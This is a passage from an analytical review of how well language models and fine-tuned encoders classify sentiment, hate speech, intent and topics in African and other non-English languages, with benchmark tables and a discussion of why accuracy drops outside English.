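| Amharic | 25.5 | 70.7 | 77.5 | 75.6 | 57.2 |
| Algerian Arabic | 44.9 | 65.8 | 70.9 | 72.3 | 64.6 |
| Kinyarwanda | 35.4 | 59.1 | 68.3 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| Yoruba | 43.7 | 65.5 | 74.3 | 70.2 | 74.6 |
| Hausa | 38.2 | 64.8 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 81.7 |
| Igbo | 33.6 | 60.4 | 56.9 | 67.8 | 79.8 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 60.8 | 76.0 | 74.5 | 67.1 | 52.1 |
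| Mozambican Portuguese | 31.2 | 42.8 | 46.4 | 62.1 | 64.8 |
| Tigrinya | 33.5 | 58.9 | 70.2 | 61.5 | 24.5 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 44.0 | 59.0 | 63.7 | 61.2 | 62.3 |
| Swahili | 33.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 | 57.9 | 61.4 |
| Twi | 48.9 | 54.3 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 56.0 |
| Xitsonga | 46.1 | 50.0 | 55.9 | 46.5 | 38.8 |
| Oromo | 24.7 | 37.3 | 42.8 | 43.1 | 24.3 |
| Average | 38.9 | 58.6 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 58.2 |

The paper gives the encoder's Hausa score as 81.7 in one place and 62.7 in another. The higher figure is more believable, since every other version of the encoder scored between 79 and 83 in Hausa.

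Belay and colleagues' encoder averages more than four points below GPT-4o and Gemini on sentiment, although they write that it beats the prompted models. The deficit comes from Oromo and Tigrinya, for which *AfriSenti* has no training tweets. Over the other 12 languages, the three models are practically tied, with averages of 63.8 for the encoder, 64.4 for GPT-4o and 63.6 for Gemini. The encoder beats GPT-4o by 13 points in Hausa and 12 in Igbo, the two languages with the most training tweets, and loses to it by 18 in Amharic.

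Even this comparison may overstate how well the chatbots did against the encoder. The paper describes all the scores as macro-F1, but some of the weaker models' results look odd for that measure. Llama 2 scored only 25.5 in Amharic, yet it came within three points of GPT-4o in Twi and within half a point in Xitsonga. A weak model can come that close on accuracy by giving nearly every tweet the most common label, but doing so would score at most about 33 on macro-F1. The leaderboard may therefore use accuracy, or an F1 that gives common classes more weight. In that case, the encoder's macro-F1 would be the stricter measure.

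GPT-4o's scores in Amharic and Oromo differ by 32.5 points, but the tests also differ, and the Oromo labels are especially unreliable. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower in Swahili than in Kinyarwanda, even though Swahili has far more text online than most of the other languages. This gap is not enough to conclude that GPT-4o understands Kinyarwanda better.

A second test, by Adebara and colleagues, gave similar results with fewer languages. They showed models a few examples and asked them to label the sentiment of texts in three African languages. Command R+, a less well-known open model, labelled 69.7% correctly, compared with 56.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 56.3% for GPT-4o.

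### Hate speech in 15 African languages

*AfriHate* tests how well models sort tweets into hate, abuse and neither. It averages scores over five prompts rather than reporting the best one. GPT-4o's macro-F1 rose from 62.7 without examples to 71.7 with 20. An encoder fine-tuned on all 15 languages together reached 78.2.

The encoder beat GPT-4o given 20 examples in 13 of the 15 languages, and by 24 points in Hausa. The exceptions were Algerian Arabic, which has only 716 training tweets, and Yoruba, where GPT-4o led by three points overall. The whole Yoruba collection contains just 150 hateful tweets. In a single run, the encoder had an F1 of 84 for abuse in Yoruba but only 12 for hate, where GPT-4o had 53, so a moderator looking for hate speech in Yoruba would be much better off with GPT-4o.

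The ranking of languages also changes with the task. When given no examples, GPT-4o scored third highest in Swahili among 15 languages for hate speech (73.7) but eleventh among 14 for sentiment (57.9). Some of the difference probably comes from the tests, because researchers collected and labelled the two sets of tweets differently.

### Conflicting results for Setswana

One sentiment study that did include English, *Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis to Detect Social Challenges*, found no gap. It collected 16,787 South African tweets in English, Sepedi and Setswana on ten government topics, such as health and policing, and gave them to five models without solved examples.

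| Model | English F1 | Sepedi F1 | Setswana F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91.0 | 91.9 | 93.2 |
| Dolly 2 | 91.5 | 93.3 | 92.5 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 91.6 | 93.6 | 92.4 |
| PaLM 2 | 93.2 | 94.5 | 94.3 |
| GPT-4 | 94.1 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

All five models scored lowest in English. If these figures are right, LLaMA 2 and its contemporaries were already excellent at classifying sentiment in two low-resource languages.

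There are good reasons to doubt these figures. Single models had error rates between 8% and 13%, but a vote among the five models had an error rate of 0.5%. If five models each mislabeled 10% of tweets and their mistakes were unrelated, three or more would be wrong on about 0.9% of tweets. A vote can do a little better when the wrong models choose different labels, but 0.5% still requires the mistakes to be almost unrelated. That is hard to believe, since a sarcastic or ambiguous tweet tends to mislead several models at once. The vote's F1 was also only 97.5, which is surprisingly low for an error rate of 0.5% unless one class is very rare.

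For a newer Setswana test, described in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues had three native speakers label 3,565 tweets. The best model they tested, GPT-5 with solved examples in the prompt, had a macro-F1 of 62.2. That is 33 points below the older study's score for GPT-4, a much weaker model.

Some of GPT-5's apparent errors are probably labeling errors. The annotators' agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Most of their disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. The tweets may also be unusually hard, because a language-identification program rated about 30% of them as more likely to be in another language, usually Sepedi.

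Still, 62.2 is the more believable figure. Over the whole collection, two annotators agreed on the label for a little over 80% of the tweets, so a model scoring 95 would match the official labels more often than native speakers matched each other. GPT-5's score is also close to GPT-4o's average on the *AfriSenti* tweets. The older study is therefore weak evidence that no gap exists, and the newer one can't show how large the gap is because it has no English tweets.

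### Intent, topic and inference in African languages

Other tasks allow a direct comparison with English. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) brings together results on a smaller version of AfroBench, which covers 14 African languages and has no sentiment task. The report is from October 2026, but the models in it are older.

| Model | Intent: English / African average | Topic: English / African average | Inference: English / African average |
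|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 84.0 / 31.4 | 89.3 / 66.6 | 67.8 / 43.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.6 / 55.2 | 87.3 / 74.2 | 65.5 / 51.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.6 / 82.5 | 86.8 / 84.9 | 87.0 / 66.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.8 / 84.4 | 89.7 / 84.8 | 88.5 / 67.5 |

On intent classification, Gemma 2 scores 53 points lower in the African languages than in English, while GPT-4.1 scores three points lower. Gemma 2 is only four points worse than GPT-4.1 in English, so an English-only comparison would not show how badly it does in the African languages.

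Inference is harder for all four models. In English, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 are about as accurate on inference as on topics, but in the African languages their accuracy drops by about 21 points on inference and by five or fewer on topics. A model can recognize an obvious topic in a language it handles poorly, but it may need to understand a small word like "not" or "until" to tell whether one sentence contradicts another.

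Topic scores vary widely around the average. Gemini 2.0's scores in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic were comparable to its English score, and its lowest were in Wolof, Luganda and Oromo. The average also depends on which languages are tested. Azime and colleagues also report results from mSTEB, a broader test that uses the same kind of topic items in about 200 languages. On that test, GPT-4o averaged 74.9% for African languages and 88.2% for those of western, northern and southern Europe, while Gemma 3 27B averaged 59.9% and 85.1%. Near-English topic scores are therefore typical only of the better-supported African languages.

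### Twenty-five decision models in 14 languages

Du and colleagues ran the largest recent comparison. They chose the 27 highest-ranked open-weight models on the Decision Index, a leaderboard for decision models, and were able to run 25 of them. The leaderboard's public tests are all in English. The 25 models have between 26 and 57 billion weights. Thirteen are built on Google's Gemma 4, eight on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and two on the older Qwen3.5. The other two each combine a Gemma model with a Qwen one.

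Each model answered 36,920 questions from 75 tests covering 17 kinds of task. To measure the losses outside English, the researchers used only parallel items, with 1,880 in English and 23,746 matching items in 13 other languages. They calculated the difference from English within each test, then averaged across the tests so that a large test wouldn't dominate the result.

Every model was less accurate in each of the 13 languages than in English. The average loss was 3.5 points, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 4.0. The table gives the loss in points for each language.

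| Language | All models | All models, human translations only | Gemma 4 models | Qwen3.8 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 7.8 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 15.4 |
| Swahili | 7.3 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| Thai | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| Hindi | 4.8 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Arabic | 4.1 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Vietnamese | 2.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Indonesian | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Chinese | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
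| Russian | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| French | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Spanish | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| German | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Malay | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Malay has the smallest loss in the first column, partly because of the type of translation used. On human translations alone, the models lost more in Malay than in Spanish, French, German or Russian, and they lost the most in Swahili instead of Tamil. The exact order isn't very meaningful, because the mix of tests changes along with the type of translation. The broad grouping is more reliable. Losses are small in the European languages, Chinese, Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese, larger in Arabic, Hindi and Thai, and largest in Swahili and Tamil.

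#### Differences between models

Hardly any models had losses in Tamil close to the average. All eight Qwen3.8 models lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points, and the other 17 models lost between 2.9 and 5.7. One developer's Qwen3.8 model lost 15.0 points, while its Gemma 4 model lost 3.0. The choice between Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 makes almost no difference in German, Spanish and Malay.

A model's accuracy in English is a poor guide to its accuracy in other languages. Over all the tests, the 25 models' English accuracy ranged only from 87.1% to 91.4%. The model ranked second in English came 13th when Du and colleagues averaged over all 14 languages, and the model ranked 17th in English came first. A company that needs a classifier for Tamil should therefore test models in Tamil before choosing one, even if it can afford to label only a few hundred texts.

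#### Differences between tasks

The average loss also varies widely from task to task.

| Task | Test | English accuracy | Average loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | XNLI | 91.1% | 9.8 |
| Subject knowledge | MMLU | 91.7% | 8.3 |
| Toxicity | RTP-LX | 56.6% | 6.1 |
| Intent | MASSIVE | 92.2% | 5.5 |
| Reading comprehension | Belebele | 98.8% | 4.7 |
| Harmful requests | PolyGuardPrompts | 90.8% | 4.7 |
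| Paraphrase | PAWS-X | 85.3% | 1.8 |
| Maths | MGSM | 91.4% | 1.3 |
| Topic | *SIB-200* | 89.3% | 0.1 |

Accuracy on topic labels barely drops outside English. People translated all the topic items, so easy machine translations can't explain the small drop. On inference, the error rate doubles, from about 9% to 19%. Reading comprehension loses only half as many points, but its error rate rises from about 1% to 6%, a much larger relative increase.

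Du and colleagues calculated that the test accounts for 24% of the variation in the losses, the language for 13%, and particular combinations of test and language for another 35%. The average loss for a language or a task is therefore a poor predictor of the loss for a specific combination, such as toxicity in Swahili. Scores on reasoning tasks fell about 4 points in both Swahili and Tamil, while scores on knowledge questions fell 13 points in Swahili and 20 in Tamil.

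The largest drop is for toxicity in Swahili, where accuracy on human translations is 37 points lower than in English. The models averaged only 56.6% on the English toxicity items, so in Swahili they were right about one time in five. Accuracy that low suggests a problem with the Swahili items or their labels as well as with the models. It also contrasts with *AfriHate*, where Swahili was among GPT-4o's best languages, although the models, texts and label definitions all differ. The drop is a reason to check a Swahili toxicity filter carefully, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how often the filter will fail.

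The researchers left sentiment out of these calculations because the collection's sentiment tests use different texts in each language. The loss on sentiment could resemble the loss on topic classification, since a word like "terrible" is an easy clue in any language, or the loss on inference, since many reviews are mixed or indirect. A small loss seems more likely for reviews with an obvious attitude.

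Nearly all of the 25 models share one of three starting points, so they are less varied than their number suggests. The study also included no proprietary chatbots.

### Recent chatbots

The best evidence on recent proprietary chatbots comes from French and Japanese, two languages with plenty of data. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy, 2026) tested three chatbots on 500 Amazon reviews in each language, half positive and half negative. For comparison, it tested mDeBERTa, an encoder fine-tuned on natural language inference but not on sentiment.

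| Model | French | Japanese | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.4% | 96.0% | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.4% | 96.0% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 96.2% | 0.6 |
| mDeBERTa | 92.2% | 88.4% | 3.8 |

The three chatbots' differences could easily be due to chance. With 500 separate reviews per language and about 96% accuracy, the 95% interval is roughly the measured difference plus or minus 2.4 points. The encoder's interval is wider but still just excludes zero, with a measured difference of 3.8 points. Despite similar accuracy across languages, the chatbots missed more positive than negative reviews in French but showed no clear difference in Japanese.

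This test was easy because Rajiv and colleagues left out three-star reviews, so the models never had to recognize neutral texts, which the Setswana annotators disagreed on most. They also didn't test English. Their results make a large gap between French and Japanese unlikely for clear-cut reviews, but don't rule out a gap for tweets, three-class labelling or a language like Setswana.

*Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (2026) extends the comparison to languages with less data by testing whether models can tell if a sentence needs a citation. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-5 averaged 72.2 in eight high-resource languages, 69.0 in five medium-resource ones and 67.3 in five low-resource ones, while Gemini 2.5 averaged 70.4, 68.7 and 65.9. The drop of about five points from high-resource to low-resource languages is smaller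 than the differences among the high-resource languages, where GPT-5's scores ranged from 66.3 to 79.6.

Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered Gemini's average score across all 18 languages from 68.7 to 66.6. In one medium-resource language, its score fell from 72.2 to 47.4. A drop that large in a single language looks more like a problem with the prompt or answer format than a failure to understand the text.

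Nobody seems to have published a sentiment test of a chatbot released in the second half of 2026 that uses parallel items in English and a low-resource language. The closest result is GPT-5's score of 62.2 in Setswana, but GPT-5 is an older model and the result has no English score to compare it with. *NusaX* would be a convenient place to start because its test texts are already parallel.

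## Why accuracy falls outside English

Models lose much of their accuracy outside English before anyone trains them to classify text. The reasons are hard to establish because the proposed causes tend to occur together. Languages with little text online often also differ from English in grammar and script, and models often split their words into many pieces.

| Proposed cause | What should happen if it matters | Evidence so far |
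|---|---|---|
| Little pretraining text | Accuracy rises with the amount of text in the language | Correlations, plus experiments with fine-tuning data |
| Words split into many tokens | Accuracy falls as words split into more pieces | Correlation for accuracy; experiments on token counts and on learning new languages |
| Competition for a model's capacity | Adding languages to a model of fixed size lowers accuracy | An experiment on small encoders |
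| Internal processing that leans on English | Languages similar to English do better | Measurements inside LLaMA 2; mixed correlations with accuracy |
| Missing cultural knowledge | Losses are largest on local content and remain after translation into English | Comparisons between tests |

None of this evidence is about sentiment labels specifically.

### Losses already present in the base model

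Du and colleagues gave their questions to the three base models behind the decision models, before any decision tuning. The table shows how many points of accuracy each base model loses outside English, next to the average loss for the published decision models made from it.

| Base model | English accuracy, untuned | Tamil loss: untuned / published | Swahili loss: untuned / published |
|---|---|---|---|
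| Gemma 4 31B | 85.4% | 3.9 / 4.0 | 5.9 / 5.8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 83.2% | 21.4 / 15.4 | 14.6 / 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 84.8% | 16.3 / 4.6 | 10.6 / 9.1 |

The three base models are within about two points of each other in English, but Qwen3.8 loses more than five times as much accuracy as Gemma 4 in Tamil. Decision tuning can't have caused that difference, because the base models hadn't gone through it yet. Du and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from pretraining.

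Qwen3.5 suggests that such a loss may not be permanent. The two published decision models built on it lose only 4.6 points in Tamil, while the smallest loss Du and colleagues achieved by fine-tuning the same base model was 9.6. The published models' training data is secret, so outsiders can't tell what made the difference. Their Swahili loss barely improved, so they may have been trained on something specific to Tamil or related languages. The comparison is approximate because Du and colleagues ran the untuned models with their own software and most of the published ones with the developers' software.

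The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in losses goes with the language and how much with the base model. In simplified form, the calculation treats each loss as a sum:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average} + \text{language effect} + \text{base effect} + \text{effect of the combination} + \text{remainder}$$

Four of their group averages are enough to see how it works.

| | German loss | Tamil loss |
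|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 models | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.8 models | 1.3 | 15.4 |

The four losses average 5.65. Tamil is 4.05 above that on average and German 4.05 below, while Qwen3.8 is 2.7 above and Gemma 4 is 2.7 below. For Qwen3.8 in Tamil, adding these effects to the average gives 5.65 + 4.05 + 2.7 = 12.4, but the actual loss is 15.4. The remaining 3 points are the effect of combining that language with that base model, and this effect has the same size in all four cells. Squaring the three effects gives 16.4, 7.3 and 9.0, so in this example language accounts for 50% of the variation, the base model for 22% and the combination for 28%.

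Over all 25 models and 13 languages, language explains 60% of the variation and the base model 34%. Of that 34%, only 4 points come from some base models doing worse in general. The other 30 come from particular pairings of base model and language, such as Qwen3.8 and Tamil. Differences between models that share a base account for just 3%. The share for language is much higher than the 13% in the researchers' other calculation because this one first averages each model's losses over the tests.

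The 60% covers every difference between languages such as Tamil and German, including the amount of text, the script, the grammar and the quality of the translated test, so it can't be used to tell which differences cause the loss. It also depends on which languages and models are in the study. Without Tamil and Swahili, where the base models differ most, the base model's share would probably be much smaller.

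### Share of the pretraining text

A model learns words and grammar from examples, so it should do worse in a language that makes up little of its pretraining text. Meta pretrained LLaMA 2 on 2 trillion tokens and published the language shares of that data. The token counts below are rough conversions from those shares.

| Language | Share | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English | 89.70% | 1.8 trillion |
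| Unidentified, including program code | 8.38% | 168 billion |
| German | 0.17% | 3.4 billion |
| French | 0.16% | 3.2 billion |
| Chinese | 0.13% | 2.6 billion |
| Japanese | 0.10% | 2.0 billion |
| Indonesian | 0.03% | 0.6 billion |

Meta's list includes only languages that make up at least 0.005% of the training data, or about 100 million tokens, and neither Swahili nor Tamil is on it. But a small share can still be a lot of text. If a model were pretrained on ten times as much text with the same shares, 34 billion tokens would be in German, which may be plenty for labelling a review.

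The broadest evidence for this cause is a correlation across 2,660 languages. Arčon and colleagues asked models about the grammar of each language, for example whether adjectives come before nouns. The size of a language's Wikipedia and the availability of text collections predicted accuracy better than its location or language family did. However, these questions test knowledge about a language, which a model could pick up from a grammar book written in English. The best model, GPT-4o, got only 36.7% right, and no model did better than always giving the most common answer would have.

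MultiBLiMP, a study that Arčon and colleagues summarize, tests something closer to the skill a classifier needs. It measured whether 42 models assign higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones in 101 languages. Accuracy in a language correlated strongly with how often that language appears in Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages.

Some experimental evidence supports this too. When Du and colleagues replaced 2,000 of 24,000 English fine-tuning examples with Tamil ones, Qwen3.8's Tamil loss fell from 19.6 to 13.9 points. More Tamil can therefore help a model that is weak in Tamil, but these were labelled examples added after pretraining. A direct test would be to pretrain the same model several times with different amounts of Tamil, which is expensive at this size.

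#### Languages that do better or worse than their data predicts

Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, found large exceptions. They gave three models short scenarios in 12 languages, each followed by a question. One scenario was "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question was whether Mary deceived Lucy. Forty native speakers of each language answered the same questions, and each model answered them 40 times. The table gives the estimated percentage of right answers for six of the languages.

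| | English | Spanish | Catalan | Italian | Greek | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 94 | 95 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 82 | 94 | 92 | 89 | 72 | 59 |
| Grok-3 | 91 | 92 | 87 | 91 | 66 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75 | 91 | 77 | 93 | 63 | 51 |

Every model scored higher in some other language than in English. GPT-4o scored ten points higher in Catalan than in English, although English has far more text. All three models did worst in Japanese, which also has plenty of text. People got 98% of the Japanese questions right, so the questions were not confusing to them.

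Catalan probably benefits from its similarity to Spanish, since much of what a model learns from Spanish also applies to Catalan. Malay may benefit from Indonesian in the same way. On human translations, the decision models lost less accuracy in Malay than in Chinese, even though Chinese has far more text. A language's share of the training data therefore understates how much of that data helps the model with that language.

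The amount of text on the web also can't explain why base models differ in which languages they handle worse. Gemma 4 loses more accuracy in Swahili than in Tamil, while the reverse is true of Qwen3.8. Google and Alibaba could draw on roughly the same web, so the difference must come from the text they selected or from something else in how they built the models. A breakdown of each model's training text by language, like Meta's, would help settle which.

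### Tokenization

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens before a model reads it. It can only use tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, which developers build before training the model. Silfverström (2026), in *The Nordic token tax*, describes the usual method:

1. Start with single letters.
2. Find the two pieces that most often stand next to each other in a large body of text, and add the combined piece to the list.
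3. Repeat until the list is full.

Suppose the text contains *good* ten times and its Swahili equivalent *nzuri* twice, and the list has room for three more entries. The three rounds could add *go*, *goo* and *good*. The English word is then a single token, while the Swahili word is still five separate letters. In a real example from Silfverström, *meeting* is one token for GPT-6.1, while the Swedish *mötet* is split into *mö* and *tet*. The same 3,000 sentences take between 32% and 68% more tokens in Swedish than in English, depending on the model.

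The difference can be much larger in other scripts. Many tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and an Amharic or Malayalam character takes three, so a rare word can take several tokens per character. The Coalition for Language Equity in AI Research (CLEAR), a group of companies, academics and nonprofits according to LILT's *Introducing CLEAR* (2026), published a comparison in September 2026. In it, one sentence took 13 tokens in English, 26 in Malayalam and 78 in Amharic. In one model, the count varied up to 17-fold across 200 languages, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026).

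A fragment such as *tet* means little by itself, so the model has to work out a word's meaning from several pieces, some of which it has rarely seen. More tokens also make a model slower and more expensive to use, and they fill up the limited amount of text it can read at once. These effects are less relevant to classification, and the limit rarely matters for a tweet.

*The Token Tax* (2025) found that African languages with more tokens per word scored lower on multiple-choice knowledge questions. This correlation doesn't show that tokenization lowers accuracy. Developers build the vocabulary from text that is mostly in large languages, so a language with little text gets both fewer training examples and more tokens per word. The study also left Amharic out of its statistical analysis because it resembles the other languages less, although Amharic's high number of tokens per word would have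 made it a useful test.

Other results suggest that a high token count doesn't have to mean low accuracy:

- GPT-4o's best sentiment score in 14 African languages was in Amharic, though the tests differ in difficulty.
- On the hardest subject in *The Token Tax*, the gap between English and the African languages was about 25 points for ordinary models and 12 to 14 for models that reason before answering. Reasoning does not reduce the number of tokens in the question.
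- Fine-tuning normally leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so the published Qwen3.5 models presumably split Tamil words just as the untuned one does. They still lose far less accuracy.

Asturian, a small language of northern Spain, could help separate the effect of tokenization from that of the amount of training text. According to IT之家, it is absent from Common Crawl but needs relatively few tokens because it uses the Latin alphabet and resembles languages such as Italian. If tokenization mattered most, models should do well in Asturian. But its similarity to Spanish would also help them, so good results could not be attributed to tokenization alone.

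In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett and colleagues (2025) reduced the differences in token counts between languages by choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language's tokenizer and by letting tokens extend across spaces. Simply enlarging the vocabulary did not reduce them. The experiments don't show how much reducing these differences would improve accuracy.

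Abagyan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026), in *One Tokenizer To Rule Them All*, found that models learn new languages more easily after pretraining if their tokenizer already covers those languages. This is experimental evidence that the tokenizer affects what a model can learn, but the finding is about adding languages later, not about the gap in a finished classifier's accuracy between languages.

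### Competition for capacity

All of a model's languages share a fixed number of weights. Sharing helps when what the model learns from one language also applies to another, as with Spanish and Catalan, but it hurts when the languages differ in more ways than the weights can store.

XLM-R's developers tested this trade-off in 2019 by pretraining encoders of the same size on different numbers of languages and measuring their accuracy on natural language inference. Going from 7 languages to 15 improved accuracy, especially in languages with little text. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in all languages, and overall accuracy was 67.7% with 100 languages, compared with 71.8% with 7. Making the model larger recovered some of the loss.

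This is probably the best experiment on any of the five causes, because the researchers changed the suspected cause during pretraining and then measured accuracy on a classification task. Its results may not apply to current models, which can have a hundred times as many weights. A model that large may fit 100 languages without much conflict between them. However, Abagyan and colleagues still list limited capacity, scarce high-quality text and limited computing power as obstacles to pretraining on many languages.

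If competition contributes to the losses, they should also be smaller in larger models. The Gemma 3 results fit this, since ability carried over from English much better in the 27-billion-weight version than in the 1-billion one. But Google also trained the larger version on more text, so size may not be the only reason.

Size doesn't explain the Tamil results. Gemma 4 has 31 billion weights and Qwen3.8 has 27 billion, a difference far too small to account for losses of 3.9 and 21.4 points. Qwen3.8 also doesn't seem to lack capacity in general, because the decision models built on it lose no more in German or Spanish than those built on Gemma 4.

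### Processing that leans on English

Another proposal is that models internally convert other languages into something close to English, do most of their processing in that form, and convert the result back. Each conversion could lose information. If so, accuracy should drop least for languages that resemble English.

A language model processes text in layers, and researchers can estimate which word it would produce if it stopped at a given layer. In 2024, a team at EPFL, a Swiss university, did this with LLaMA 2. When the model translated the French *fleur* into Chinese, the estimate from the middle layers was the English word "flower", and the Chinese word appeared only in later layers. The model's internal concepts may lie closer to English words because nearly 90% of its training text was English, and the team didn't conclude that it thinks in English. The measurements also don't show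 that favoring English in the middle layers causes mistakes.

A similar claim about GPT-3.5 has weaker support. Moskvina and colleagues describe a study that concluded GPT-3.5 translates internally, but object that the study relied heavily on test data that GPT-3.5 itself generated.

Their own results don't fit the simplest version of the idea, in which English should always come out on top. They also fitted a regression to see which features of a language predict accuracy. If $p$ is the probability of a right answer, the formula is:

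$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 d_{\text{Spanish}} + b_2 d_{\text{English}} + b_3 w + b_4 s + b_5 ws + u$$

Here $d$ is how far the language's vocabulary is from that of Spanish or English, $w$ is whether it uses a non-Latin script, $s$ is the size of the language and $u$ is the difficulty of the question. For GPT-4o, $b_1$ was −0.6 for distance from Spanish, so each extra unit of distance multiplied the odds of a right answer by $e^{-0.6}$, or about 0.55. One extra unit would lower accuracy from 90% to 83%, for example. With the other factors held constant, GPT-4o did slightly better in languages further from English, but this effect was much smaller.

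Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse in languages further from English, as the proposal predicts, but distance from Spanish mattered more for them too. For all three models, a language's size mattered much more if it had a non-Latin script. DeepSeek-V3 did somewhat worse in larger Latin-script languages than in smaller ones.

This regression is a weak basis for conclusions about languages in general. It fits six coefficients to 12 languages, only five of which use non-Latin scripts. The paper's p-values are very small because it counts every answer separately, but repeating a question 40 times doesn't add languages. The researchers also chose Spanish as a reference point after seeing that models did well in it, which makes an advantage for languages similar to Spanish more likely to appear.

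One of Du and colleagues' experiments shows that skills pass between languages. Training Qwen3.8 on English maths questions raised its accuracy on Tamil maths from 55.7% to 84.3%, with no Tamil maths in the training data. But training that does little harm in English can damage performance in Tamil. Training on an English retrieval task, in which the model judges whether a passage is relevant to a query, lowered its Tamil accuracy on that task from 93.7% to 67.0%, while its English accuracy stayed within three points. So the two languages share some of the model's processing, though neither result shows that the shared part is English.

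### Cultural and pragmatic knowledge

A model can interpret every word of a review correctly and still misclassify its sentiment. Many British writers use "quite good" as faint praise, while many American writers mean it more warmly. Telling which is meant requires knowledge of how people use the phrase, which is part of what linguists call pragmatics. Interpreting other reviews requires knowledge of local facts, such as whether a three-hour wait at a particular government office is normal.

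If models lack this knowledge, translating the text into English shouldn't help, because the translation doesn't supply it. In *CulturALL*, accuracy on everyday cultural situations was lower after translation into English, which fits that prediction. If the models' only problem were reading the original language, the English versions should have been easier. But the translations may also have removed details that the models needed, so the result doesn't prove that the models lacked the knowledge.

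Missing cultural knowledge probably explains little of the loss that Du and colleagues measured. Most of their parallel tests were translated from English, so they contain few questions about life in Tamil Nadu or Tanzania. Yet the losses were largest on knowledge questions, where the Qwen3.8 models lost 33 points in Tamil and the Gemma 4 models lost 13. The models usually answered the English versions of these questions correctly, so they had the knowledge but sometimes failed to use it in Tamil.

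Cultural knowledge is more likely to matter for toxicity, because how offensive a word is depends on who uses it and where. On the human-translated toxicity items, accuracy fell sharply in Swahili and by 20 points in Thai. But no experiment has separated cultural misunderstanding from bad labels or failure to read the text.

An evaluator could separate language errors from gaps in cultural knowledge with a few hundred texts originally written in the language. Speakers of the language would first check the labels, then translate each text into English and write a sentence explaining any local reference or unusual politeness. The model would label the original, the translation, and the translation with its explanation. Errors that disappear in the plain translation suggest that the model misread the language, while errors that disappear only with the explanation suggest that it lacked cultural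 knowledge.

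## Testing for and explaining a lean towards positive labels

Language models don't all lean towards positive labels. GPT-3.5 leaned positive on a set of English reviews and tweets, while GPT-4 leaned negative on the same texts. Three chatbots from 2026 lean slightly negative on French reviews, and some models lean positive on tweets but negative on forum comments. Scarce data may strengthen a lean that a model already has, but it is a poor explanation for LLaMA 2's high ratings, which were about as high in English as in the other nine languages.

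### Accuracy by class

The simplest test for skew is to calculate accuracy separately for texts that people label positive and texts they label negative. A model with positive skew is more accurate on the positive ones. Rajiv and colleagues made this comparison on their French and Japanese Amazon reviews.

| Model | French: positive / negative | Japanese: positive / negative |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.6% / 99.2% | 95.2% / 96.8% |
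| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% / 99.2% | 94.4% / 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.4% / 99.2% | 95.6% / 96.8% |
| mDeBERTa | 92.0% / 92.4% | 92.4% / 84.4% |

Each chatbot had a negative skew in French, where it labelled between 14 and 21 positive reviews negative but only two negative reviews positive. The encoder mDeBERTa had no skew in French but a positive one in Japanese, where it labelled 39 negative reviews positive and 19 positive reviews negative.

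Rajiv and colleagues' figures don't establish their conclusion that the chatbots' lean is specific to French. The chatbots also did better on negative reviews in Japanese, by a smaller margin. GPT-5.4's margin was 7.6 points in French and 3.2 in Japanese, and the 95% interval for the difference between those margins is roughly 4.4 ± 5.0 points. The intervals for the other two chatbots also include zero, so all three may lean slightly negative in both languages. For mDeBERTa the difference is 8.4 ± 7.3, which is just enough to conclude that its skew depends on the language.

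The labels could also explain some of the lean. They come from star ratings, so a four-star review that mostly describes a defect counts as positive. A model that calls it negative may have read the text correctly. To check this, people would have to label the same reviews without seeing the stars.

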